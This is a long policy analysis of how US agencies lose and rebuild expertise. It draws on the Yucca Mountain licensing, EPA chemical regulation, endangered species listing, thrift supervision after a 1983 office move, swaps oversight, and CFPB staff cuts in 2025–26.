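Politics is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. The MSPB's long gap without a quorum ended three years before the cuts of 2025, whereas the CFATS lapse was still in effect when they came. In fiscal 2025, MSPB staffing fell by a tenth and CISA lost three-quarters of its chemical-security staff, though the two counts are not strictly comparable. The MSPB had a legal duty to hear appeals, and it received more than 20,000 between February and September 2025, many from people the government had just dismissed. CISA's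 chemical staff had no compulsory inspections to carry out. Legal duties may help an agency keep its people when money is tight, but an administration that disliked CFATS might have cut the staff even if they had been busy.

The MSPB concluded that staff need more authority during a gap. FEDmanager's *MSPB Nearing Full Clearance of Backlog Cases* describes an interim rule to let certain cases proceed without a quorum. The Board lost its quorum again in April 2025 and regained it in October, when a second member joined. Its regional judges continued to work, and they decided 9,664 cases in fiscal 2025, according to MSPB's *Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026).

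### Expiry dates in practice

The chemical distributors' trade association told the compliance firm 3E that Congress had renewed CFATS four times before 2023. The association said that one senator, Rand Paul, then held up the bill for reasons unrelated to the programme, though Paul had also criticised CFATS itself.

Congress often postpones a decision on renewal by passing a temporary extension. Bergeson (2026) reports in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* that on 2 September 2026 President Trump signed a stopgap spending law that also extended the EPA's authority to charge fees under the main US law on toxic chemicals. Another stopgap extends the liability protections in a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, but only until 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*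 that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them to 2035.

Stopgaps prevent the immediate losses that followed the end of CFATS, but they provide no evidence of whether a programme works. They also leave staff and companies planning only as far as the next deadline. Murray pointed out that chemical companies set their security budgets years ahead, which is why CISA had always asked Congress for long renewals.

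## How hard is it to rebuild? Nuclear waste, toxic chemicals and endangered species

Congress has not revived the chemical security programme, so nobody knows how long CISA would need to rebuild it. Some other agencies have had to restart work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear facilities, restarted part of its largest licensing case in 2014 and finished that part in a year. EPA began using a long-neglected power over toxic chemicals in 2016 and then missed most of its deadlines. The Fish and Wildlife Service, which decides what animals and plants receive legal protection, had to stop for only a year but needed about two years to catch up.

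### Closing down Yucca Mountain

In 1982 Congress told the Department of Energy (DOE) to find a place to bury spent fuel from nuclear power stations, and in 1987 it limited the search to Yucca Mountain, in the Nevada desert. DOE applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in June 2008 for permission to build a repository there. The NRC's technical staff then had to check the application and publish their findings in a five-volume safety evaluation report. Its administrative judges had to hold a hearing, much like a trial, on about 300 objections from the state of Nevada, nearby counties and others. DOE's scientists would have to defend the application as witnesses.

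The Obama administration decided against the site, and in March 2010 DOE asked to withdraw its application. According to GAO's *Commercial Nuclear Waste* (2011), DOE said that the site was not a workable option and that other solutions could win wider agreement, but it did not cite any technical or safety problem. An NRC licensing board refused the request because the law required the NRC to judge the application on its merits.

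DOE and the NRC wound down the work anyway. The NRC still had the legal authority and duty to decide the case, but in October 2010 its chairman ordered staff to stop writing the safety report, a month before they expected to publish the volume on the repository's safety after closure. The NRC then lost its funding for the work. Its budget request for 2011 cut the programme from 99 posts to 32, and its request for 2012 left none, according to GAO's *Commercial Nuclear Waste* (2017).

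In March 2010 the Department of Energy (DOE) told the roughly 180 federal employees in its Yucca Mountain office that their jobs would end by 30 September. It offered them no incentive to stay and help with the shutdown, and they left as soon as they found other work. Another 60 scientists and engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, the government laboratory that led the research, moved to other projects. DOE closed most of its 500 contracts and sent truckloads of furniture and computers to other sites and to schools. It never approved a formal plan for the shutdown or assessed how hard it would be to restart the project.

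The NRC also dismantled a hearing centre in Las Vegas that it had spent about two years and $2.4 million finding and equipping. In August 2011 it shut down the Licensing Support Network, the online system that let all parties search one another's evidence.

Both agencies took much more care to preserve their documents than their teams. DOE kept and backed up 17 major databases and archived about 60 million emails and 14,000 cubic feet of paper. NRC staff wrote up their unfinished analysis in technical reports but left out any conclusion on whether the application met the rules.

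### A court orders the NRC to finish

Several states, counties and other parties sued, and in *In re Aiken County* (2013) the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals ordered the NRC to resume its work. The NRC had argued that it did not have enough money to complete the case. According to the law firm Van Ness Feldman, the court pointed out that the NRC still had about $11.1 million in unspent funds. The court held that the agency had to continue until the money ran out or Congress changed the law. Including money already committed to contracts, the NRC had about $13.5 million, which was enough to finish the safety report but not to hold the hearing, so the commissioners restarted only the report.

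The staff came back quickly. By the end of February 2014 the NRC had filled 39 of the 40 posts on the review, almost all with people who had worked on Yucca Mountain before, some for decades, according to the NRC's *Monthly Status Report* (2014). They had already resumed work on nearly three-quarters of the report's 43 chapters. The NRC planned to finish in about 12 months, in January 2015, and published the last two volumes on January 29. The work cost $8.36 million, compared with an estimate of $8.31 million, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Waste Fund Expenditures* (2025).

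Few government projects finish so close to their schedule and budget, but the conditions were favourable. Work had stopped for just over three years. The NRC also regulates reactors and other nuclear sites, so many of its geologists and engineers were probably still available. Its long-standing contractor, the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses, had kept a core staff with the right skills. The reviewers had also drafted much of the report before they stopped.

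The report also seems to have been serious work. The staff concluded that DOE's design met the safety requirements, subject to some conditions. But they recommended against authorising construction because DOE had not secured the necessary land and water rights and a supplement to its environmental study was missing (NRC, 2015). Parts of the application had gone out of date. In one volume, the NRC noted that DOE's organisation had changed since 2008 and that scientists had published more relevant research, and its staff addressed these changes where they affected the review. However, no opponent has yet been able to challenge the report in a hearing, which would be its hardest test.

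The NRC then turned to the missing supplement on the repository's effects on groundwater. It again asked DOE to write the supplement, and DOE again declined, but provided updated analysis. NRC staff wrote it themselves between March 2015 and May 2016, spending $1.58 million of a $2 million budget. DOE had first declined in July 2009, before it dismantled its team, so its later refusal is not necessarily a sign of lost capacity.

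Once this work was done, the capacity dispersed again. The NRC disbanded its Yucca Mountain directorate in 2016, and the contractor's last 33 people on the project moved to other work. By May 2025 the NRC had $209,094 left of the original $13.5 million.

### The hearing that never restarted

The judges suspended the hearing in September 2011, and it has not resumed. In 2014 the NRC estimated that it would need $330 million and up to five years to restart and finish it. The estimate assumed the agency would have to equip a new hearing centre, replace the document network, run several panels of judges at once and handle as many as 100 new objections. It covered only the NRC's costs. Nevada put DOE's share at $1.7 billion, according to the trade newsletter RadWaste Monitor, but Nevada opposes the repository and so has a reason to make the process look expensive.

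Only part of the $330 million is the cost of rebuilding, because the hearing would have been expensive even without the shutdown. Officials expected each objection to take about a day and a half of hearings, or 450 days for 300 objections. Spread over five years, $330 million is $66 million a year, which is within the range of $29 million to $70 million a year that Congress had given the NRC for Yucca Mountain before the shutdown. The rebuilding cost is the money spent on things the agencies had before, such as the hearing centre, the document network, the teams and the time that witnesses would need to prepare. Neither the NRC nor GAO has calculated that cost.

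DOE had named 48 expert witnesses for the first round of questioning, and GAO contacted 12 of them. Eight estimated how long they would need to prepare to testify again. Their answers ranged from a few weeks to eight months, and half said more than four months. They estimated that a new expert with similar credentials would need anywhere from a few weeks to three years, with six of the eight saying at least a year. GAO summarized this as new experts needing about twice as long.

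Eight former witnesses are a small sample, and they may overrate how hard they would be to replace. DOE officials thought a new expert was unlikely to need several years, because the department had designed the application so that a newcomer could trace each conclusion to its source. But some of the former witnesses' assumptions were optimistic. Five assumed that the data and documents would be available, and two assumed that DOE would have a working quality-assurance programme, although it had shut its programme down.

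A larger problem might be assembling enough people at once. Officials at DOE and Sandia told GAO in 2011 that recruiting the right mix of scientists had taken years, and that it had been hard to turn independent researchers into a team that could work under nuclear safety rules. By 2017 about a third of Sandia's former Yucca Mountain staff had retired. The rest still worked at the laboratory on other projects, so a manager could in principle have called them back. The NRC's panel of judges had shrunk from 19 full-time members to 11, and officials said it could take a year or more to find a new judge.

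Former DOE officials thought a new office could manage with 15 to 60 federal employees and about 150 contractors, far fewer than before, because much of the scientific work was finished. The office would still need people who understood the original effort.

Nobody has tested these estimates. The first Trump administration asked for $120 million in its 2018 budget to restart licensing of Yucca Mountain and begin a temporary storage programme, but the project remains stalled, according to *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States* (Larson, 2026), a report for Congress's research service. By September 2025 the government had paid $12.2 billion to utilities and reactor owners because it had no repository to take their fuel. Political and legal opposition caused that delay, not the loss of expertise. The present administration wants to store waste in states that volunteer for it, according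 to *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan* (Northey and Camacho, 2026). In August 2026 Nevada's senators proposed a law to rule out the site for good, according to *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (Portuondo, 2026).

### A power that EPA stopped using

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave EPA the power to restrict or ban chemicals already on the market, but the agency used it on only a handful of substances. Its most ambitious attempt, a ban on most uses of asbestos, took about ten years to prepare and came out in 1989. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, ruling that EPA had not shown it was the least burdensome way to deal with the danger. EPA then hardly used the power again until Congress rewrote the law in June 2016.

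EPA was still allowed to act during those 25 years. It kept its authority and its chemicals office, and could have tried again with better evidence. The case therefore can't show whether a legal bar drives people away, but it is a useful example of an agency that had to resume a difficult kind of work after a generation without practice.

The 2016 law dropped the test that had defeated the asbestos ban and gave EPA deadlines. The agency had to start with ten chemicals, setting out what each review would cover, then evaluating the risks and writing rules to control them. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that EPA finished the first step on time for all ten, but missed all but one of the deadlines that followed. One important deadline passed in June 2020, and the EPA Office of Inspector General (2020) warned that the agency risked missing more because it had not planned its staffing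 and resources, and recommended that it work out which skills it lacked. Three years later, GAO similarly recommended that EPA align its workforce planning with its duties under the law.

Lost practice probably doesn't explain the missed deadlines, because EPA fell about as far behind on work in the same programme that it had never stopped doing. It had reviewed new chemicals before they went on sale throughout the years when it left existing ones alone. The 2016 law required it to make a formal decision on each new chemical, normally within 90 days. According to GAO, EPA typically met that deadline less than 10 per cent of the time between 2017 and 2022.

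Money and workload probably explain more. EPA said that funding for the programme stayed flat for the first six and a half years of the 2016 law, partly because the previous administration never asked for an increase, according to Chemical Processing's *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process*. EPA benefits from this explanation, but GAO agrees that the law increased the agency's workload. GAO also found that EPA struggled to recruit and train the people it needed, and more money would not have solved that problem immediately.

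Lost practice may also have contributed, though its effect can't be separated out in these figures. Before EPA could apply the new law, it had to write general rules on how it would choose and evaluate chemicals, and opponents challenged three of its first four framework rules in court. If EPA had kept regulating chemicals in the 1990s and 2000s, it would have had more experience of which arguments judges accept. EPA banned chrysotile asbestos, the only type still in use in the country, in March 2024, almost eight years after the new law and more than 32 years after the court defeat.

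EPA reorganised its chemicals office in 2020 and filled gaps with experts from its research, air and waste offices, according to JD Supra's *EPA Provides Report to Congress on Its Capacity to Implement Certain Provisions*. This works only while those offices have people to spare. In July 2025 EPA announced that it would shrink to 12,448 employees, from 16,155 that January, and close its Office of Research and Development, which had supplied some of the experts. In May it had said it would move more than 130 scientists and other specialists into the chemicals and pesticides office to work on overdue reviews. The programme might therefore have gained people while the agency as a whole lost nearly a quarter of its staff, though the newcomers may have needed long training before they could do chemical risk reviews.

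GAO's recommendation on workforce planning was still open in January 2025, along with two others on chemical risks. Officials in the new-chemicals division also told GAO that they had no systematic way to ensure they followed the main practices for managing their performance. In 2026 the programme's authority to charge companies fees rested on a stopgap spending law, so its income was still not settled. Ten years after Congress rewrote the law, EPA was again using its power over existing chemicals but had not built the workforce it needed to do so.

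### One year without new endangered species

The Endangered Species Act protects an animal or plant once the government has listed it. In April 1995 Congress barred the Fish and Wildlife Service from making final decisions to list species or to designate the habitat they depend on. The ban was a rider to a defence spending law, which also took back $1.5 million of the listing budget. From October, stopgap laws left the listing programme with little or no money, so most of its remaining work stopped. President Clinton ended the ban on 26 April 1996, using a waiver that Congress had included in a new spending law.

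By then 243 species proposed for protection were waiting for a final decision. The Service put them ahead of almost everything except emergencies, and took roughly two years to work through most of them. For some species it reopened public comment to gather newer information. Other species that might have needed protection waited longer to be proposed.

Some of the 243 would have been waiting anyway, because the law normally allows a year between a proposal and a decision. The Service also restarted with limited money. The two years therefore reflect a queue and a tight budget more than any loss of skill. The files were recent enough that the evidence had lost little value, and the biologists who wrote the proposals had been away from the work for about a year at most, too short a time for most of them to forget how to do it.

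Even so, catching up took about twice as long as the freeze had lasted. NHTSA needed only about 15 months to issue a full fuel-economy rule after its six-year ban, but it had no backlog because the ban had already set the standards for those years. When work piles up during a freeze, an agency may need extra staff to catch up even if it has lost nobody.

### When headcount recovers before experience

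In 2019 the Department of Agriculture moved most jobs at two research agencies, the Economic Research Service and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, from Washington to the Kansas City area. Many employees refused to go, and the agencies lost most of their staff but kept their money and duties. Neither agency regulates anything, and nobody stopped either from working.

GAO found in December 2022 that the Economic Research Service at first published fewer reports and the Institute took longer to process research grants. By the end of fiscal 2021, two years after the move, both had largely recovered their staff numbers and output. But most of their employees were new and had much less experience at the agencies than the people they had replaced.

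Judged by headcount alone, the recovery looked complete. The quick return of output suggests that new staff can soon learn routine work, especially when some colleagues remain to teach them. It is weaker evidence about work that comes up rarely, such as defending a disputed model before hostile lawyers. The NRC's review, by contrast, had 134 people working on it at its peak, including contractor staff. In 2014 the agency brought back far fewer, but nearly all of them knew the case.

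| Case | How long work stopped | Time to recover | Cost of recovery | Quality afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC safety report on Yucca Mountain | Just over 3 years | 1 year | $8.4 million | Complete, but untested in a hearing |
| Yucca Mountain hearing | More than 15 years so far | Up to 5 years to restart and finish, by the NRC's estimate | $330 million for the NRC, most of it not due to the stop | Unknown |
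| EPA's control of existing chemicals | About 25 years of disuse | Most deadlines missed in the first 6 years | Funding stayed flat | Rules issued late, some challenged in court |
| Endangered species listing | 1 year | Roughly 2 years for most of the backlog | No separate figure | No clear sign of decline |
| Agricultural research agencies | No stop, but most staff replaced | About 2 years for headcount and output | No separate figure | Less experienced staff |

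The length of the stop does not by itself explain the differences. Work on the NRC's hearing and its safety report stopped within a year of each other, and the NRC had the same files and legal duty for both. It finished the report because a court forced it to act and it had enough money left for that one task. The hearing also needed DOE, which had dispersed its team, and 17 other parties, most of whom had lost their lawyers or experts too. Work that depends on several organisations is harder to restart because each of them has to rebuild.

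### What files keep and what leaves with people

The Yucca Mountain documents survived partly by luck. In 2011 the parties to the case sent the NRC their evidence on hard drives and discs, about 40 million pages from DOE alone. Staff believed they could pay for looking after these records only from a special fund for nuclear waste, and Congress had just refused to let them use that fund to close the project. So for about 27 months they made no backup or detailed inventory and did not check whether the drives still worked, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Method for Retaining and Documenting Information* (2014). The NRC's lawyers clarified the funding question in May 2013, but staff made no backups until the commissioners ordered the restart that November.

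When the NRC did load the files into its main records system, only around 160 out of millions caused problems, some because they were corrupted or too large. In other freezes too, a ban on spending can stop even the cheapest preservation if staff fear that copying a file would break the law. A legislature could avoid this by stating in the ban that the agency may still maintain its records.

Search tools become obsolete sooner than the documents they cover, but an agency that has kept the documents can replace the tool. The administrator of the Licensing Support Network warned in 2010 and 2011 that reviving it would be very difficult after five years and would probably fail after ten, because software would change and its staff would leave. The ten years ended in 2021. By then the NRC had already made the whole collection public in another system, in 2016, and some of the parties thought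 that system would serve at least as well.

Records are less useful for learning how people reached their judgements. A former DOE witness and a newcomer would have the same files, so the difference in the time they would need is a rough measure of this weakness. Four of the former witnesses told GAO that a newcomer would probably also need help from the people who had done the original work.

DOE made little attempt to record what those people knew. McMahon, Appel and Whitley acknowledge in *Knowledge Preservation for Repository Systems* that DOE's staff at Sandia gathered the project's data, documents and physical samples, but had no time to collect the knowledge of the hundreds of people who had taken part. They also estimate that the papers a developer submits to its regulator are probably less than 1 per cent of the written information behind them. A regulator that kept only the official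 file would therefore lose most of the written reasoning too.

The NRC did more, though late. It spent about $784,000 in fiscal 2017 and 2021 on reports that explain its rules for Yucca Mountain and how staff had reviewed the application. It wrote one of them because so much time had passed since any significant licensing work. The reports cost far less than a hearing would, but their value is hard to judge because nobody has yet had to use them to train a new reviewer.

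Recorded interviews are useful only if people can find what they need in them. Sandia filmed more than 1,500 hours of interviews with retiring nuclear weapons engineers in the 1990s and early 2000s. The recordings went almost unused for over a decade because searching them was so slow. In 2012 the laboratory brought in retirees to pick out clips of five to ten minutes and label them by subject, and current engineers now use the collection. The retirees talked mostly about mistakes and about approaches that had worked, and seldom dwelt on technical details.

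Sandia began a similar effort for nuclear waste in 2019, described in Sandia Lab News' *Retaining knowledge of nuclear waste management*. Experts led long question-and-answer sessions, which the team recorded and transcribed for other staff. The site that holds them soon had about 2,000 visits a month from a programme of 180 people. The visits show that staff find the site useful, but not that it would shorten the year a new witness spends preparing.

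For weapons, Sandia supplements recordings with classes, in which more than 250 current and retired engineers teach about 1,500 students a year. Where possible, the people who did the original work teach the classes on older designs. An agency can have its former experts teach after a three-year freeze, when most of them are still working somewhere. After 20 years, many of them will have retired or died, and their successors will have to work from the files.

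## Does lost or missing capacity do harm? Evidence from financial oversight

A regulator's slow recovery harms the public only if something goes wrong in the meantime that a stronger regulator would have prevented. This is hard to show for chemical plants or spacecraft, where disasters are rare. Financial oversight offers better evidence because lenders fail fairly often and each failure causes a loss that can be measured in money. In 1983 a US supervisor of savings banks lost most of its experienced staff but kept all its powers. From 2000 Congress kept regulators largely out of the swaps market, so they never learned to oversee it. Since February 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has lost work, funding and staff at the same time.

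### The supervisors who would not move to Dallas

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, are US lenders that take deposits and have traditionally made home loans. In 1983 twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks oversaw them under a board in Washington. Each region had examiners, who checked a thrift's books against the rules, and supervisors, who judged whether its loans and managers were sound and pressed its directors to correct problems.

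The ninth district, which covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, had its office in Little Rock, Arkansas. Texas had wanted the office in Dallas since the 1950s, but Arkansas's members of Congress blocked the move until their influence weakened. The office moved in September 1983, only a few months after the Washington board approved the plan. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that the office offered its staff little help with relocating, and that 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned, including its chief. Almost all of the 11 who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. Only two field supervisors remained, and they split a district of almost 500 thrifts spread over 550,000 square miles.

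The examiners worked for Washington and left in smaller numbers, but the move disrupted their work too. Examinations per thrift fell by 28 per cent in the following year, while the national average held steady. Scrutiny fell by more than that, because most of the later examinations took part of a day and the earlier ones had usually taken several days. In the 1984 fiscal year 43 per cent of the district's examiners were trainees, about twice the national share. The White House budget office then ordered staff cuts, which discouraged recruitment further.

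Early in 1986 the other eleven regions lent 250 staff for a six-week campaign in the district. Examinations rose to more than three times the 1985 number, and many thrifts had their first thorough examination in two or three years. Enforcement actions rose by 76 per cent, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department.

### Comparing thrifts with and without supervisors

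Supervisors usually spend most of their time on the riskiest lenders, so a simple comparison could make supervision appear to cause risk. The move to Dallas avoids this problem because the decision was unrelated to the health of the district's thrifts. The board wanted a city with better air links, and a federal audit found no other main advantage. The regional bank's president had written beforehand that keeping the supervisors was especially important. Economists call such an event a natural experiment because it changes one thing for one group, almost as a researcher would.

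Kandrac and Schlusche, both economists at the Federal Reserve, studied thrifts with federal charters, which had to follow the same rules everywhere. From financial reports for the end of 1981 to mid-1985, they calculated the share of each thrift's assets in commercial property loans, loans for land and construction, and subsidiaries that could do business closed to the thrift itself. Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 had just given thrifts more freedom to make these investments, and most managers had little experience of them. The main equation is, in simplified form:

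risk(i,t) = γ × after(t) × ninth(i) + thrift(i) + date(t) + controls(i,t)

Here risk(i,t) is the risky share of thrift i's assets at date t. The variable after(t) is 1 from December 1983 onwards and 0 before, and ninth(i) is 1 for thrifts in the ninth district and 0 for the rest. Including thrift(i) removes lasting differences between thrifts, and including date(t) removes changes that affected all thrifts at once. The coefficient γ is the extra rise in risk in the ninth district. The method assumes that, without the move, risk would have followed parallel paths in both groups, as it did in the year before.

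On average over the whole period after the move, the risky share rose by 5.0 percentage points more in the ninth district than elsewhere, or by 3.3 points more after Kandrac and Schlusche allowed for differences between thrifts and between local economies. The gap had grown to more than 7 points by the end of 1985, and it stopped growing when the borrowed staff arrived.

Thrifts in the district also grew 15 to 21 per cent faster than others. They reported slightly more capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, but did so by relying more on items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without those items, their capital fell by about 1 per cent of assets compared with thrifts elsewhere. In the mid-1980s, the average thrift's net worth was only about 3.5 per cent of assets, even under the lenient official definition, so modest losses on the new loans could make it insolvent.

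Other events in the district could have produced the same pattern, especially the oil boom and the later fall in oil prices. Kandrac and Schlusche tested several alternative explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oil prices | Arkansas against Missouri, a similar state in another district; oil mattered little in either | Risky share rose about 5 points more in Arkansas, with controls |
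| Reckless lending in Texas | Texas against the rest of the district | No significant difference |
| Weak thrifts gambling to survive | Thrifts with high and low net worth | No significant difference in the effect |
| Unusual thrifts in the district | Each thrift against its closest match elsewhere | Similar to the main result |
| Regional economy | Similar commercial banks, which had other supervisors | No significant rise in risk |

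Manela (2018), in a discussion of the study, found the evidence convincing but thought commercial banks were an imperfect comparison. He suggested using thrifts with state charters, or lenders in the same city. State-chartered thrifts may not help much, because those with federal deposit insurance had the same supervisors and would have lost them too. He also asked whether the effect came mainly from managers of thrifts close to failure. The similar results for strong and weak thrifts count against this, although reported net worth was an unreliable guide to a thrift's health at the time.

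The study cannot separate the effect of losing supervisors from the effect of fewer examinations. The title of the journal version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), refers to both.

### What the failures cost

To estimate the cost of the harm, Kandrac and Schlusche first used thrifts outside the district to estimate how much each kind of risk raised the chance of failure between 1983 and 1990. They then applied those estimates to the extra risk that thrifts in the ninth district had taken. They found that this risk raised the odds of failure by 30 per cent, adding about 5 percentage points to the 26 per cent failure rate elsewhere. They attributed roughly 24 extra failures to the loss of oversight. At the district's average cost per failure, these cost the federal deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion, or more than $10 billion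 in 2018 prices.

This estimate is much rougher than the one for risk-taking. Manela pointed out that it does not use the before-and-after comparison, and Kandrac and Schlusche call their own calculation naive. The figure of 24 also seems to apply the 5-point increase to all of the district's nearly 500 thrifts, though they measured the extra risk only among the 170 or so with federal charters. Applying the increase to only those thrifts gives eight or nine failures and a cost of about $1.9 billion.

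On the other hand, the $5.4 billion leaves out thrifts that would have failed anyway but cost more because nobody closed them promptly. With controls, the cost of a failure as a share of the thrift's assets was about 30 percentage points higher in the district than elsewhere. The odds that a failed thrift had been short of the required capital a year earlier were also about three times as high in the district. Even the lower figure is large compared with the pay of a few dozen supervisors.

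Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020) quotes the researchers' further argument that if the absence of the thrifts' supervisor, which many people considered the least effective in the country, did this much damage, modern supervisors probably restrain risk too. The argument is weaker for a regulator whose companies have less reason to gamble than the thrifts did. Deposit insurance gave savers little reason to care what a thrift did with their money, and the thrifts had only just gained new ways to take risks.

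### A market nobody had to report

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something else, such as an interest rate. In a credit default swap, one party pays a regular fee and the other compensates it if a named borrower defaults. In the 1990s banks traded swaps privately with each other and with large customers.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, asked in May 1998 whether swaps needed more oversight. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) objected, and Congress barred the CFTC for about six months from writing new swap rules. In December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which had no end date. It put most swaps between large institutions beyond the CFTC's reach. It also stopped the SEC from writing preventive rules for swaps based on securities,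 though the SEC could still pursue fraud. Bank supervisors could still examine the banks that traded swaps, but no regulator could make the whole market report its trades.

The worldwide face value of swaps and similar private contracts then rose from $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis. Face value greatly overstates the money at risk, but it shows how much business the regulators had no way to follow. By 2007 the CFTC's staff had fallen to about 440, close to the lowest in its history, so it had few people to spare for a market it could not regulate.

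Regulators needed information about swaps most urgently in September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed with about 900,000 derivatives contracts on its books. Traders guessed that sellers of credit default swaps might have to pay out on as much as $400 billion of Lehman's debt. When the sellers settled these swaps in October, their net payments came to $5.2 billion, according to the company that kept the industry's trade records. A regulator with complete data could have told the market weeks earlier that the net payments would be small.

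The insurer AIG had sold a huge amount of protection on mortgage securities, and the Federal Reserve had to offer it an $85 billion loan the day after Lehman failed. Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) noted in an earlier draft that AIG had a federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had replaced the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989. The office's director later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that in September 2008 he still had no idea how large AIG's obligations on credit default swaps were.

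### Learning to oversee swaps after 2010

Congress reversed the exclusion in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. It gave the CFTC authority over most swaps and the SEC authority over those based on single securities or small groups of them. Most of the new rules were due within 360 days, and both agencies missed that deadline. The CFTC finished most of its rules by the end of 2013, but swap dealers did not start registering with the SEC until autumn 2021.

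The CFTC also grew, to just under 700 people in 2013, though it had asked Congress for funding for about 1,000. Its chairman, Gary Gensler, told Congress that the staff was only slightly larger than in the 1990s, while the swaps market it had begun to oversee was about eight times the size of the futures market.

Inexperience is only one possible reason for the delays. The two agencies had to write dozens of rules at once, coordinate them with foreign regulators and answer many comments, and companies challenged some of the rules in court. The CFTC's three years look fairly quick for that amount of work. Its long experience with futures probably helped, since futures and swaps carry similar risks and many of the same banks trade both. The SEC had at least as much experience with markets, so its much longer delay was probably due in large part to its priorities.

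Making the data usable took longer than writing the rules. Dealers began reporting swaps to private databases at the end of 2012, but they filled in the same fields differently and the databases used different formats. In March 2013 Scott O'Malia, a CFTC commissioner, said staff could not find the "London Whale" in the files, referring to a JPMorgan trader whose positions had cost the bank about $6 billion the year before.

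The data improved slowly. In January 2018 CFTC economists used the data to show that US interest-rate swaps with a face value of $179 trillion transferred about as much risk as $15 trillion of five-year swaps would. The agency thoroughly revised its reporting rules in 2020, and companies had to comply from December 2022, more than twelve years after Dodd-Frank. An agency can hire lawyers and economists within a few years, but it also needs thousands of companies to describe their trades in the same way. The CFTC could not start on that while the law barred it from overseeing the market.

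### Did the exclusion help to cause the crisis?

In its 2011 report, the Commission's majority called the 2000 law "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". It argued that credit default swaps had encouraged investors to buy risky mortgage securities, that AIG could sell protection without setting aside money to pay for it, and that the web of contracts between large firms had spread panic. All six members of the majority were Democratic appointees. One of them, Brooksley Born, had chaired the CFTC when it raised the issue in 1998, so she had a personal stake in this conclusion.

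Peter Wallison, one of the four Republican appointees, replied in his dissent that the Commission had found no evidence that credit default swaps spread the crisis from one firm to another. He regarded AIG as an exception and blamed the crisis on government housing policy. The economist René Stulz (2010), in *Credit Default Swaps and the Credit Crisis*, also concluded that the swaps did not cause the crisis, and that the swap market worked well for most of the crisis's first year. Mortgage losses would have hurt banks even without the swaps. AIG also lost billions by investing cash from a securities-lending business that it ran for its state-regulated insurance companies.

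The main difficulty is guessing what the CFTC or the SEC would have done with the power. Legal authority was clearly not enough to make a regulator notice the problem, since the Office of Thrift Supervision could examine AIG and still missed the danger, and bank supervisors could examine the largest dealers. But no supervisor of a single company could have added up positions across the market, and a requirement to post collateral from the start would have made AIG's business much more expensive. The exclusion therefore seems more likely to have worsened the panic of September 2008 than to have caused the losses behind it. Its effect on the panic cannot be measured because every large dealer worked in the same unreported market, leaving no comparison group.

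### A bureau told to stop

The Dodd-Frank Act also created the CFPB, which enforces consumer law on mortgages, credit cards, student loans and similar products. In February 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became its acting director and ordered staff to stop most of their work, although the law behind the bureau had not changed. Both Vought and President Trump have said they want to close the bureau, which only Congress can abolish (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

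The bureau's first layoff plan would have cut about 88 per cent of its staff, including 90 per cent of those who supervise companies, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. A federal judge blocked mass layoffs in March 2025, and the government appealed. In 2026 it proposed a smaller plan to cut 1,152 full-time posts, or 67 per cent (GAO, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, December 2026). In June the appeals court refused to let the layoffs begin immediately (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans...*, 2026) and sent the plan to a district judge for review first (Law360, *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*). The litigation was still going on in December.

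Many employees left without waiting for the courts. GAO found that 679 people, almost 40 per cent of the bureau's staff, retired or resigned between January 2025 and July 2026. That implies the bureau shrank from about 1,720 people to roughly 1,040. The new plan would cut nearly half of those who remain, leaving about 570.

The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, not annual spending laws, and Vought declined to request any. *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reported in September that a federal judge had ruled his refusal unlawful and unconstitutional, and that two other judges had ruled similarly. However, a 2025 law nearly halved the amount the bureau may draw. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *GAO details CFPB reorganization funding cuts and litigation* (2026) describes that cut as a durable constraint, so the courts could save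 the staff's jobs without restoring the money to pay for them.

### Fewer cases, and less to measure them by

GAO found that the bureau closed 83 per cent of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57 per cent of its enforcement cases. The bureau has since conducted fewer examinations than in the past. It used to start between 8 and 56 enforcement cases a year. *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* (Legum, Crosby and Sims, 2026) puts the average at about 29 and reports that the bureau started only one case between April 2025 and October 2026. At the old average, it would have started more than 40.

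An agency with three-fifths of its staff could have brought far more than one case, so most of the drop in cases reflects a decision to do less. The administration does not hide this. The bureau told GAO that its new priorities would reduce the burden on companies and respect the legal limits on its authority. It also plans to leave more supervision to states that have "ample authority" and use it. In an earlier GAO report, the bureau's acting leaders said they aimed to carry out its legal duties with a smaller, more efficient agency. *Democrats preview tough oversight of CFPB post midterms* (Williams, 2026) reports that Vought was unapologetic about the cuts when he appeared before a House committee in July 2026.

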